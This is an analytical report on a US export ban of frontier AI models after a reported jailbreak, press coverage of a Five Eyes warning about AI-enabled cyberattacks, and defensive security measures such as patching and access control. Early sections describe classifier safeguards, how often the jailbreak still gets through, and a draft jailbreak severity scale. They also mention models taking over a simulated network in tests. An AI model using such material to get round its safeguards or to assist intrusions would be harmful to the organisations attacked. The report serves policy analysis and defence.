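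Anthropic responded by working with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and stop the main model from answering when a request looks dangerous. Anthropic had set Fable 5's existing classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, so that a small failure would let through only innocent ones. It calls this the safety margin and says the Amazon result fell within it.

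That figure applies only to one technique. It doesn't cover jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet, and Anthropic expects people to find more. Even with this technique, someone who tries a hundred times might get through once. Anthropic says that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can spot people who keep trying. The new classifier also interrupts users' ordinary programming work more often.

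Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The claim is striking because CAISI belongs to the department that imposed the ban, and the old safeguards are the ones that had supposedly failed. But Anthropic is the only public source for it. The Center for AI Safety noted reports that, days after the June executive order, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

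The public evidence supports Anthropic's technical argument better than the government's. The government may have known more, but Kessler, given the chance to say so in July, said only that the government makes "its own independent assessments".

### The terms for lifting the ban

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity to the government. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objected that the letter set no criteria for reimposing it and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. The firm was not neutral, because it had represented Legion, but its objection is valid.

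Anthropic promised designated officials early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, join the new vulnerability clearinghouse, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It wanted a common standard for all frontier developers, which would spare it from being the only company under such terms.

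Part of that standard is a scale for jailbreaks, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. No agreed scale existed in June, so a government that heard the word "jailbreak" could not easily tell a nuisance from an emergency. The draft asks four questions:

- **Capability gain.** How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
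- **Breadth.** On how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation.** How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a real attack?
- **Discoverability.** How easily can an attacker learn the technique?

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the scale underrates a danger, but they cannot lower it.

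Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated level 0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour would score zero.

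Anthropic says that weaker models matched every result in the Amazon report. If so, that jailbreak would probably also start at level 0. Anthropic was therefore helping to write a scale that would give a very low rating to the jailbreak the government had punished it for. The principle is still sound, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does not make anyone less safe. But as freely available models get better at hacking, a jailbreak of the same model will score lower and lower, even though the world is becoming more dangerous.

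### Was the ban connected with the statement?

Many reporters put the two events side by side. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026) noted that the agencies had named no AI company, then mentioned Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as the subject of recent industry discussion. The American Conservative said the warning followed the export controls, which is chronologically correct, though it attributed the controls to the State Department. TechSpot's *Five eyes articles* went furthest, combining a Senate briefing, the jailbreak, the ban and the "Five Eyes alarm" into one story.

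No official has said publicly that the agencies' statement led to Lutnick's letter, or the reverse. The agency heads did not mention the ban or any company, and Lutnick's letter did not mention cyber security, according to Gizmodo. The closest thing to an official explanation came from unnamed officials, who told Axios that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the statement's urgency. However, the US licensing rule covers two American models and does not address Chinese or Japanese ones.

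The statement and the block may be connected. The NSA and CISA both signed the statement and had duties under the executive order of 2 June. The NSA was also reportedly using one of the Mythos models in cyber operations against adversaries. People in those agencies were probably worrying about the same models in the same weeks as the officials at Commerce.

But the other four governments had no reason to sign a defence of the ban, and Britain was lobbying against it. The agency heads also told organisations to use AI to defend themselves, which would be odd in a statement supporting an order that had just taken away the best defensive tool. Six agencies in five countries probably also needed more than ten days to agree on a text, which would mean they started before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. That timing is a guess, because none of the agencies has described the drafting.

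The US block and the Five Eyes warning came within ten days of each other, most likely because both were reactions to Mythos Preview, which had shown in April how good models had become at hacking. By June, parts of several governments were responding to it separately, so the timing doesn't imply that the two were coordinated.

### Does export control help against the danger the agencies described?

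If the ban helps, it does so by giving defenders more time. The official who spoke to Axios wanted a few weeks to strengthen government systems, and Trump's order had set 30-day deadlines for that work, which fell on 2 July. The ban ended two days before that. Lutnick said it was lifted because of Anthropic's progress, so the timing may be a coincidence, but officials got most of the weeks they had asked for. Anthropic had little reason to object to the principle of delaying access, since it had kept Mythos Preview from the public so that defenders could patch their software first.

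Blocking access is also more useful early on. If open-weight models are only months behind, as the best estimates suggested, a government that wants to slow the spread of hacking skills has to act before they catch up. Cutting off foreign users would also slow any foreign laboratory trying to copy Fable 5 by distillation.

The ban also gave the government bargaining power. Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler how a voluntary scheme could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". That probably makes cooperation more likely, but it also makes the scheme much less voluntary than Trump's order had promised.

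The ban covered one model out of many. Chatham House argued that such restrictions will not fully prevent powerful AI from spreading, and that holding back a model just before release does not slow the development of better ones. Anthropic could keep developing Mythos 5's successor throughout the eighteen-day ban, and other companies could keep working on their own models. Girnus pointed to the 1990s, when the US government tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners by similar means and largely failed.

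The ban also seriously affected defenders. On 2 June Trump had told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to frontier models where appropriate. Ten days later, a letter from his commerce secretary led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from everyone, including American hospitals. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview were among the best public evidence of what such models can do, but it had to stop testing that model's successor. Chatham House thought shutting out allied testers left everyone with weaker evidence for handling a shared crisis.

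Nationality is a poor way to identify attackers. Under the letter, an American criminal in Ohio could use Fable 5, while a British nurse working in the same town might not be allowed to. A lawyer with more time to write the rule would presumably have based it on who the user was and what they wanted to do. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggested that Commerce restricted foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available, not because it wanted to cut off Europe. That seems right, and if so, the United States had no suitable law.

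RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* found reasonable arguments for graded access, in which vetted experts get stronger versions of a model than the public does. Its complaint was about who sets the grades, by what published criteria, and what people denied the stronger versions can do about it. RUSI contrasted the American order's classified threshold with the European Union's AI Act, which lets officials demand access to models and evaluate them under published rules.

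The block may also push foreign customers toward models from other countries. Stefanie Kam, a China specialist in Singapore, thought American companies could adapt to a narrow directive but that a sweeping one "risks pushing innovation offshore while China advances", according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Sakana AI soon advertised its Fugu Ultra system as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". If a bank in Singapore switches to an open-weight Chinese model because it might suddenly lose access to the American one, no American company will be able to see its requests or use classifiers to block them. The eighteen-day ban alone is unlikely to have driven many customers away, but repeated bans might.

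So export control makes some sense as an emergency measure when a jailbreak has opened up a closed model's full hacking skills and nothing comparable is available elsewhere. The public evidence does not show that this was the case in June 2026. Export control would also have made little difference to the organisations the agency heads were writing to, because they patched slowly and ran old systems whose flaws several other models could already find.

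Anthropic and many of its defenders did not object to all government oversight of AI. Two days before the ban, Amodei had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. In its protest on 12 June, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a Transformer article by a supporter of AI oversight, called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the government had. Kessler expected more rules on releases of frontier models, but told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

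## How did the press report the warning?

Most outlets quoted "The timeline is not years, it is months" correctly, but their opening lines went beyond the warning in describing what would happen within those months. The agency heads had written only that AI would transform attack and defence. That was too abstract for a headline, so journalists wrote that AI would soon make security practices out of date or bring down governments, depending on the outlet.

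### How far did the headlines go?

Two big news agencies, Reuters and the French agency AFP, stayed fairly close to the warning's text. At Reuters, Satter opened by describing AI as "poised to supercharge offensive hacking capabilities", then quoted the whole sentence about attack and defence. AFP built its story on the milder sentence from the last page, about assumptions going out of date, but opened a little more strongly, writing that models could "outsmart" current security know-how. The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) carried AFP's story in Singapore, under a headline about AI outpacing "cybersecurity norms" in months.

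CNN went further, opening its story, which Scripps News republished, with AI models whose attacks "could overwhelm the defenses of governments and businesses". Davies's Euronews article, *AI cyber threat is 'months, not years' away, Western intelligence agencies warn*, described models "wreaking havoc on governments and businesses". Axios used the word "crippling". Philippine Times' *AI months away from taking down governments*, a story from the Russian state broadcaster RT, opened with hackers who could soon "cripple governments, businesses, and critical systems". The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reported that models capable of "taking down governments and businesses" were only months away.

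The agency heads did not write about attacks on governments, and the word "government" appears in their statement only in the names of two parent bodies. The worst outcome they described was "major operational and financial crises", which they said preparation could prevent. Gizmodo's headline, *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*, has more support than RT's because a crisis is at least related to a catastrophe, but the heads did not call one imminent.

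The table compares eight claims with the closest wording in the statement. One claim comes from TechRadar's *'Act now'*, which credits the Guardian as its source.

| Outlet | Claim in its headline or opening | Nearest words in the statement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder, relaying the Guardian | Models able to take down governments and businesses are months away | "fundamentally transforming both offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" | Absent |
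| CNN, in Scripps News | Models whose attacks could overwhelm governments' and businesses' defences are months away | "Breaches will occur" | Stretched |
| CyberScoop | Models able to wreak havoc will be publicly available within the year | "lowers barriers for malicious actors" | Absent |
| TechRadar | Models "specialized for cyber attacks" are months away | "Frontier AI models are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" | Absent |
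| NTD | An intelligence oversight council issued the warning | "As the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies" | Absent |
| Reuters, by Satter | AI is about to supercharge offensive hacking | "accelerates the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats" | Supported |
| AFP, in The Straits Times | AI can outpace cybersecurity norms in months | "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years" | Supported |
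| BetaKit | AI-powered threats could lead to "crises" | "major operational and financial crises" | Supported |

TechRadar's mistake matters because the agency heads were writing about general-purpose models. A reader would instead picture a purpose-built weapon, which a government could ban without affecting ordinary AI products.

CyberScoop's claim about public release also appeared in The Next Web, where Stanciuc (2026) described such AI as "months, not years, from public release" in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*. Someone who believed this would wait for a product launch as the sign of danger, although criminals could get such a model without one.

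### How the claims spread

The number of similar headlines is a poor guide to how many journalists read the statement and reached the same view. CyberScoop and Euronews, for example, both reported that the agencies had warned about "sluggish patching loops", a phrase the agency heads never used, so one outlet probably drew on the other. Both also presented the heads' list of actions for organisations to take as a list of weaknesses that AI would exploit.

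A story could also change as it moved between publications. The Brussels Times' *AI could bypass cybersecurity measures 'in a matter of months'* (2026) closely follows AFP's report, apparently by way of another language. "Breaches will occur" became "Breaches are inevitable", still inside quotation marks. AFP wrote that the White House wanted to block "states", meaning American states, from writing their own AI rules, but the Brussels Times wrote that it was discouraging "other nations" from doing so. The new headline also changed the meaning, from AI outpacing norms, which would leave the rules out of date, to AI bypassing a company's security measures, which would be a break-in.

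The word "devastating" may have spread between reports in a similar way. Satter used it to describe the hacks that models such as Mythos "are said to allow", and did not attribute it to the agencies. Democracy Now!'s *"Five Eyes" Intelligence Alliance Warns AI Models Pose Huge Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) said the alliance had warned of "devastating cyberattacks". It also said that AI "could soon lower barriers" for hackers, although the agency heads had said this was already happening. Computer Weekly's headline had also described a current danger as a future one.

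### What readers did not hear

Headlines and opening lines were where the press most often left out the defensive half of the forecast. The American Conservative reported that frontier models would "fundamentally transform offensive cyber capabilities", omitting the part of the agency heads' sentence about defence. The Decoder's headline also mentioned only offence, but its article gave the full quotation, as did most other outlets' articles, so people who read past the headline could usually learn that AI was expected to help defenders too. The heads were partly responsible for the imbalance, because they had opened by saying that AI would help defence "over time" but was speeding up threats now.

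Some reports also changed the intended audience. The agency heads addressed "boards and executives" and "leaders across industry", but "leaders" can also mean presidents and prime ministers. NTD, an American broadcaster, reported a warning to "world leaders and businesses", and The Decoder reported one to leaders "in business and politics". The statement was mostly about how companies should run their computers, but it sounded like a warning about national survival once reports presented governments as both the audience and the victims.

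The press covered the advice to boards unevenly, although it was the most useful part of the warning for anyone able to act on it. None of the three widely reprinted stories, by Reuters, AFP and CNN, mentioned boards or quoted the line about cyber risk being a "leadership responsibility". They did include some of the technical tips, such as patching and replacing old systems. Axios, NTD, TechRadar and RT quoted something about leadership but left out the request to give security chiefs "authority and resources", which Euronews included.

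The trade press covered the recommended actions better. Cybersecurity Dive opened with what business leaders should do, and Computer Weekly printed all five practical actions in full. In Infosecurity Magazine, *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) presented the statement as a call to action for organisations. The American Hospital Association's item for its members (AHA, 2026) mostly listed the recommendations.

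The agency heads were trying to reach company directors, who are more likely to see CNN than Cybersecurity Dive. Still, a general newspaper has a fair reason to leave out such advice, since few of its readers sit on a board.

### How Anthropic became the story

Much of the coverage was about Anthropic. Four of the ten paragraphs in AFP's story, and nine of the fifteen in NTD's, are about the company or the US order against it. The agency heads had given no example of a dangerous model, and Anthropic's was an obvious one for journalists to use, because the order was only ten days old and had affected customers around the world.

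Several outlets reported that the agency heads had named no company. The emphasis on Anthropic could still mislead readers into thinking that switching off its models would have solved the problem. Olivia Shen, who studies technology and security at the University of Sydney, told CNN that another developer could produce the next highly capable model. CyberScoop also reported that older commercial models and open-source ones could already exploit weaknesses.

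Axios focused instead on China. It used the warning to introduce an article about America's shrinking lead in AI, and quoted the passage about boards only near the end. The unnamed officials it cited may well have been describing a real worry, but readers could not tell which views were theirs and which the six agencies had agreed to publish.

### Coverage in Russia, China and South Korea

Russia's state media published both one of the most alarming headlines and one of the calmest. RT's headline spoke of AI "taking down governments", while the Chinese-language service of its sister outlet Sputnik said only that AI would increase cyber threats in the coming months. Sputnik's *五眼聯盟”警告：未來幾個月網絡威脅將會因人工智能而增長* (2026) quoted the warning on both attack and defence, summarised its advice on patching and access, and noted that the alliance recommended using AI for defence. Sputnik's account was fuller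 than those of several Western outlets, so hostility to the Five Eyes does not explain RT's headline very well.

Translation introduced further errors. Sputnik's Chinese version of the warning's best-known sentence means "The time left to us is not years, but months". The phrase "left to us" is not in the English original, and adding it turns a forecast about technology into a deadline.

Guancha's *五眼联盟警告：西方AI优势或在数月内被赶超* (2026) makes the same addition. The Chinese news site was relaying a Financial Times report, and its headline means that the West may lose its AI lead within months. It treats "months" as the time the lead will last, but the agency heads mentioned neither the West nor a lead.

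Guancha also accused the Five Eyes of behaving like a thief who shouts "stop thief", citing an earlier Financial Times report that the Pentagon planned to build AI tools for finding weaknesses in China's power grid. The accusation has no bearing on whether the forecast is right, but the agency heads did write about "malicious actors" and "adversaries" without mentioning that their own governments also break into other countries' networks.

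The Financial Times complained that the agencies had in effect described an arms race without "making clear what western governments themselves are doing", a criticism that Guancha and The American Conservative both repeated. According to Guancha, the newspaper also objected that the agencies were, as usual, asking companies to bear most of the cost and risk. This was probably the most substantial criticism in the early coverage, because it concerned who should pay for better security, and few other outlets raised it.

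Two other Chinese reports described the attacks as "devastating". Yan's *“五眼联盟”发表联合声明警告：数月内或出现可发动毁灭性网络攻击的AI模型* (2026), published by Huanqiu, a site in the Global Times group, credited Reuters and the Guardian. *关于AI大模型，“五眼联盟”发出警告* (2026), from the financial news service Cailianshe, used similar words. Both also said the alliance had appealed to national leaders. Cailianshe gave Chinese business readers a practical reason to care about the story by adding that the American ban had made people worry about political interference with closed models and take more interest in open-source ones.

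In South Korea, Financial News' *Five Eyes Warns of AI-Armed Cyberattacks Within Months* (2026) opened with attacks from "adversaries such as China and Russia", though it said further down that the statement named neither country. The agency heads had warned that "those who delay" would face growing risk, meaning delay in acting on any of their advice, but Financial News changed the quotation to "Those who delay adopting AI". Guancha placed the same warning directly after a sentence about AI tools, although the two are on different pages of the statement. Both outlets drew on the Financial Times, so the confusion may have started there. A director reading either version could conclude that buying AI products was the urgent task.

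The Korean broadcaster SBS more openly attributed words to the agencies that were not theirs, putting its headline, *'Breached by AI Within Months'* (Yoo, 2026), in quotation marks although nobody who signed the statement wrote it.

### Who did reporters think had issued it?

Two broadcasters, NTD and India's NDTV (in *'The Timeline Is Months'*), wrongly attributed the statement to the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, or FIORC. The council's members are watchdogs that scrutinise intelligence agencies. They include Australia's inspector-general of intelligence and Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, according to *Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (FIORC)*, a page from the office of the US director of national intelligence. None of the members signed the statement.

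The mistake probably came from a quick search for an official Five Eyes body. The American page describes the council's members as "oversight, review, and security entities". NDTV called the council a grouping of "intelligence and security entities", which leaves out oversight and review and makes it sound like a group of spy agencies rather than the bodies that inspect them.

NDTV's error about who issued the warning matters because an endorsement from independent watchdogs would have been a second opinion from people with no cyber security budget to defend. The warning came only from the agencies responsible for cyber defence. NDTV otherwise reported the statement carefully and covered the defensive uses of AI and the advice to boards at length, so the error does not mean that its journalists skipped the text.

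Many others loosely called the signatories spy agencies or intelligence chiefs. This made the forecast sound as if it was based on secret information, although the agencies had cited none.

### A defence of the stronger headlines

A headline such as "AI to transform cyber capabilities" would have undersold the warning, because the agency heads wrote it to get attention. They used "act now" in their title, called the urgency "clear" and described unsupported systems as "easy targets". Some were just as urgent in their own statements. Computer Weekly reported that Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, told the press that a "step change" in collective cyber defence was required and that recent developments were "shifting the global threat landscape". New Zealand's NCSC wrote of AI's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities "at unprecedented speed and scale".

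The agency heads had not said what a "fundamental" transformation would look like, so journalists also had to explain that. CNN reported that AI experts found the message "really stark", and it referred to overwhelmed defences. That was a reasonable guess about what worried the agencies, at least for poorly defended businesses, because models that could do serious damage already existed. One had taken over a simulated company network in AISI's tests that spring.

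This justifies strong language but not invented facts. "Supercharge" is a vivid word for something the agency heads did predict. A public release within the year and the fall of governments are separate predictions, and an outlet that makes them should say they are its own. The exaggeration also made the warning less useful to the people most at risk. Shen thought small and medium-sized businesses that had not invested in security would be "sitting ducks". An owner of such a business who read that AI would soon take down governments would have little reason to think the story was about the firm's unpatched server.

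### Did an AI write the statement?

Susan Zhang complained that the text read as if AI had written it. Her complaint is understandable, because the agency heads repeatedly deny one thing in order to assert another, a habit that many readers associate with chatbots. They write that AI "is not a future consideration – it is already here", that old systems "are not just technical debt, they are strategic liabilities", and that cyber resilience "is not an IT issue". They also use nearly the same sentence about "getting the basics right" twice in three pages.

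Other oddities suggest that people edited the text. It has "prioritize" on the first page and "Prioritise" on the second, while chatbots tend to keep to one style of spelling. Most of the spelling is Canadian, with "defence" alongside "organization", so a British, Australian or New Zealand official may have added a line to a Canadian draft. In two places on the first page, "AI" has a lowercase L instead of a capital I, an error that CNN and CyberScoop copied when they quoted the forecast. Software that reads text from a scan or screenshot often makes that mistake, but a chatbot is unlikely to.

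This evidence doesn't establish whether a chatbot drafted the warning. An official could have asked one for a draft and passed it round six agencies for changes, but speechwriters often used "not this but that" long before chatbots existed, and committees often repeat themselves. AI drafting would not make the forecast wrong, since the judgement could still have come from the agencies' analysts.

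The complaint is more useful as a caution about the widely quoted sentence "The timeline is not years, it is months", which has the same structure as the lines about old systems and IT. If that structure was a stylistic habit, whoever the writer was, "not years" may have been added for rhythm, and readers should be wary of treating it as a limit that analysts had worked out.

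## What did the agencies ask organisations to do?

The agency heads listed five practical actions, with a few short sentences on each. That is too little detail for a security team to work from, but the national agencies had been publishing longer guidance on frontier AI since April, and most of it fits under the same five headings.

One breach shows why most of the five requests matter. In July 2024, attackers got into a US federal agency through a flaw in GeoServer, a program for sharing maps and location data. The maker had released a patch on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. The attackers reached a second server on 24 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Federal Agency Compromised Via GeoServer Exploit, CISA Reveals*. CISA found that the agency had patched too slowly, had not tested its response plan, and had not kept up with alerts from its security software.

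### Reduce the attack surface

To reduce its attack surface, an organisation finds every system that outsiders can reach and disconnects or isolates those that don't need to be reachable. This stops an attack before it starts, even one that uses an unknown flaw, so it becomes more valuable as AI finds more zero-day vulnerabilities.

NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026), published four days before the statement, advises network defenders to begin with an inventory of their systems and then check which ones can be reached from the internet. It prioritises administrators' login pages, legacy systems and the computers that run physical machinery. On 9 April, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) had advised organisations that had already done this to repeat it because the threat had changed.

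For systems that have to stay connected, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence* recommends a "crown jewels approach", which means walling off the most valuable systems from the rest of the network. It also recommends separating the computers programmers use to test software from the ones customers use, and locking down suppliers' remote access.

On 30 April the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited AISI's tests as evidence that such internal walls slow AI attackers down, because Claude Mythos Preview had often stalled in the network with industrial equipment. That evidence soon looked weaker, because a later version of the model sometimes got through. Internal walls probably still slow attackers down, but the delay only helps an organisation that is watching for intruders.

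Disconnecting a system often costs little money, but it takes staff time and makes some work less convenient. Employees may need another way to log in from home, and a supplier that used to adjust a pump remotely may have to send an engineer. Systems also get reconnected when somebody opens a connection for a weekend job and forgets to close it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended automatic checks for this in its August guidance for boards.

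### Speed up patching

A patch helps only if the organisation installs it before an attacker uses the flaw. The figures below are invented for illustration, with days counted from the patch's release.

| Exploit appears after | Organisation patches after | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 30 days | 10 |
| 2 days | 30 days | 28 |
| 2 days | 7 days | 5 |

The number of days exposed is the patching time minus the exploit time, or zero if the organisation patches first. In the second row, the organisation takes just as long to patch, but its exposure almost triples because AI helped someone write the exploit sooner. To get back to 10 days of exposure, it would have to patch within 12 days.

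The same sum shows the limit of faster patching. Suppose attackers have a working exploit 10 days before the patch exists. An organisation that patches 30 days after release is then exposed for 40 days, and one that patches after 7 is exposed for 17. No patching policy can reduce exposure below 10 days. Many exposed organisations are never broken into, and the danger on a given day depends on how many attackers have the exploit and are looking for targets.

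A 30-day limit is realistic. Britain's Department for Education gives teams 30 days to fix high-severity flaws on virtual machines and 14 days to fix critical ones, under its *Vulnerability management policy*. Britain's NCSC has recommended shorter limits of five days for internet-facing systems and seven for others, according to the security company Qualys.

In practice, organisations are slower than either and getting worse. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's 2026 breach report, in which the average time to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. (*Security Stagflation* calls this average a mean, while Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* says the median rose by 11 days.) Over the same year, the typical organisation faced roughly 50% more critical vulnerabilities.

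Verizon also found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. For the first time in the report's 19 years, this was more than began with stolen passwords, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The incidents Verizon studied ended in October 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and its researchers blamed slow patching more than AI, as CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reported. Organisations were therefore already patching too slowly before the models that worried the agency heads existed.

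#### Every patch, or the worst ones first?

Separately, two of the agencies gave different advice about what to patch. In April, the Australian Signals Directorate told organisations to adopt a "patch every day mentality" and consider installing every patch, regardless of its severity rating. It reasoned that attackers can chain several minor flaws into a serious attack, and that the people who rate flaws may not keep up with the number AI finds. In June, CISA ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly while "deferring action for lower-risk vulnerabilities".

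Under CISA's directive, an agency assesses each flaw by asking whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether attackers are known to be using the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and whether they would gain total or only partial control. If the answers are yes to the first three and total control to the last, the deadline is three days. Other flaws get up to 60 days, and the least urgent can wait for the system's next major upgrade, as Inside Privacy explained. An agency can also change its deadline by taking the system off the internet, which gives it a direct incentive to reduce its attack surface.

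The GeoServer breach offers a test of both approaches. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 15 July 2024, four days after the first break-in. Under the rules then in force, the breached agency still had time to patch when attackers broke into a second server on 24 July. If the flaw had qualified for the new three-day limit, the deadline would have been 18 July, and meeting it might have prevented the second break-in. It could not have prevented the first, which happened before the flaw was listed. An organisation that actually patched every day would probably have prevented both.

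Few organisations can install every patch every day, and a team that tries may spend its week on trivial updates. By August the Australians had moved closer to CISA's position, advising boards to set deadlines according to risk and to install patches automatically where the disruption would be small. That seems the better rule for most organisations, provided they treat several minor flaws on one route into the network as serious. In May, Britain's NCSC advised organisations to start with devices at the edge of the network and work inwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*.

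Faster patching takes more work than the other quick measures, because someone has to test each update, switch the system off, install the update and fix whatever breaks. The Australian and Canadian agencies both advised spending less time on testing, which means accepting more outages from faulty updates in exchange for fewer break-ins. For an online shop, that is probably worthwhile. Small firms can avoid much of the work by renting software that the supplier runs and patches, as the Australian agency suggested, though they then depend on that supplier.

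In *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, a review by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, firms reported that AI was finding flaws faster than they could respond. Even after specialists had discarded many of the reports, the real flaws put heavy pressure on the engineers who had to fix them. A better scanner does not remove this bottleneck. The regulator told firms to look for delays in checking findings, testing patches and approving urgent changes.

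### Deal with legacy systems

The exposure in the example never ends for a legacy system whose maker has stopped issuing patches. AI makes such systems more dangerous because old flaws are well documented and writing exploits for them now takes little effort. For instance, the GeoServer intruders tried to gain more control with a tool that exploits a flaw catalogued in 2016, according to Digital Health Insights.

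Replacing legacy systems is the full solution and the most expensive of the five actions. The heads wrote only that organisations should "address" these systems. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, which repeats the five actions for organisations in Northern Ireland, gives the more practical advice that they should be "upgraded, replaced, or carefully managed". In its August guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate explained that careful management means putting other protections around the system, monitoring it more closely, and regularly checking that both measures are working until the system can be removed.

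The danger is that temporary exceptions become permanent. Allani, who spent four years running hospital computer infrastructure, writes in *Medical Device Defence* that this is the norm when a hospital cannot patch a device. Somebody files an exception, and the device stays on the network with no extra protection. One person's experience cannot establish how common this is, but giving every exception an expiry date and a named owner would be a simple remedy.

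### Why can't hospitals, factories and power companies patch faster?

Unlike offices, these organisations cannot easily switch off their equipment, often need the maker's help to change it, and risk hurting someone if an update fails.

A hospital can patch its office computers quickly. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, Luis Taveras of Jefferson Health, a hospital group in Philadelphia, said the group was setting expectations for same-day patching. Medical devices are harder to patch. MITRE's *Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (2023), a paper for the US medical device regulator, warned that updates often cannot fix old devices and that simply removing them may put patients at risk. Some devices that hospitals buy new already count as legacy. Hospitals also depend on manufacturers, whose most common response to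 a question about a known flaw, according to Allani, is not to answer.

Factories run the same control systems for decades and may plan only one or two shutdowns a year, according to the security company Palo Alto Networks. With two evenly spaced shutdowns, a patch waits three months on average. Dragos' *Electric Grid Cybersecurity* found that in 2025 a public exploit for an industrial flaw typically appeared 24 days after disclosure. A factory on that schedule would be exposed for more than two months per flaw. If AI cut the 24 days to two, the exposure would grow to about three months. This is a much smaller proportional increase than for the office in the earlier example, because the factory was already exposed for most of the wait for a patch.

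Power companies have the same trouble with old equipment, and they also have to keep the electricity on. Dragos found that about 4% of the industrial security flaws disclosed in 2025 were already being exploited on the day of disclosure, so even immediate patching would have come after those attacks began.

All three can protect a machine without changing it:

- **Isolate it.** A hospital can put its scanners on a separate part of the network, where a computer in accounts cannot reach them.
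- **Block known attacks on the way in.** "Virtual patching" uses a device on the network to recognise and stop attempts to exploit a particular flaw. Palo Alto Networks, which recommends this, also sells security products, and the method is weakest against flaws nobody knows about.
- **Check every request.** In April CISA (2026) and four other US departments and agencies published a guide to "zero trust" for industrial systems. Under zero trust, a network does not trust a person or device merely because it is already inside.
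- **Practise running without the network.** The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security told operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for long periods cut off from the internet. In practice, staff would need to know how to run the plant by hand.

Isolating a plant is difficult because many plants share services with the head office. The Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* cites login systems, remote access and backups. An attacker who takes over the office login system may then be able to get into the plant's systems, so a factory that cannot patch its machines has good reason to patch its office computers first.

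### Strengthen identity and access controls

The agency heads asked organisations to limit who can use critical systems, require strong proof of identity and review permissions regularly. These measures stop attackers from logging in with a stolen password and from moving from the first computer they break into to more valuable ones.

AI helps criminals write convincing messages that trick people into giving up passwords, which makes strong login checks more useful. It also helps them find flaws that let them bypass the login altogether, as in the case Google reported in May, and no password policy stops that. The main value of access controls may therefore shift to limiting what intruders can do after a break-in. The GeoServer intruders mostly guessed passwords to spread through the network, and took over service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people. Longer passwords and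 tighter limits on those accounts would have made both harder.

Canada's agency recommends "phishing-resistant" login checks for every account. A typical check uses a physical key that responds only to the genuine website, so an employee fooled by a fake page has no code to give away. The agency also wants staff to be able to verify internal messages cryptographically, which would help an accounts clerk who gets an urgent call in what sounds like the chief executive's voice.

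The Australians' August guidance has the most detailed list. Organisations should delete default and unused accounts, search their code and shared files for passwords, and turn off old login methods that let people avoid the newer checks. They should also give AI agents only the access they need for their task, which is a new recommendation. An agent with an administrator's permissions is as useful to an intruder as an administrator's password, and its activity may go unnoticed overnight.

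These measures are moderately expensive and require a good deal of patience. Employees lose keys and complain about extra steps, and some old programs cannot work with modern logins. Removing permissions can also cause arguments, because people tend to see access as a sign of status. A board can help by giving up its own unnecessary access first.

### Prepare for incidents

The fifth action is to prepare for when the other four fail. The agencies asked organisations to test their response plans, train the people who would carry them out, and practise containing an intruder and restoring systems. This limits the last step of an attack, when the intruder steals data or shuts something down.

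The breached US agency had a response plan, but nobody had tested it in years and it did not provide for giving outside investigators quick access, which slowed the response, according to Digital Health Insights. The agency also had software that detected suspicious activity, but staff had not continuously reviewed the alerts.

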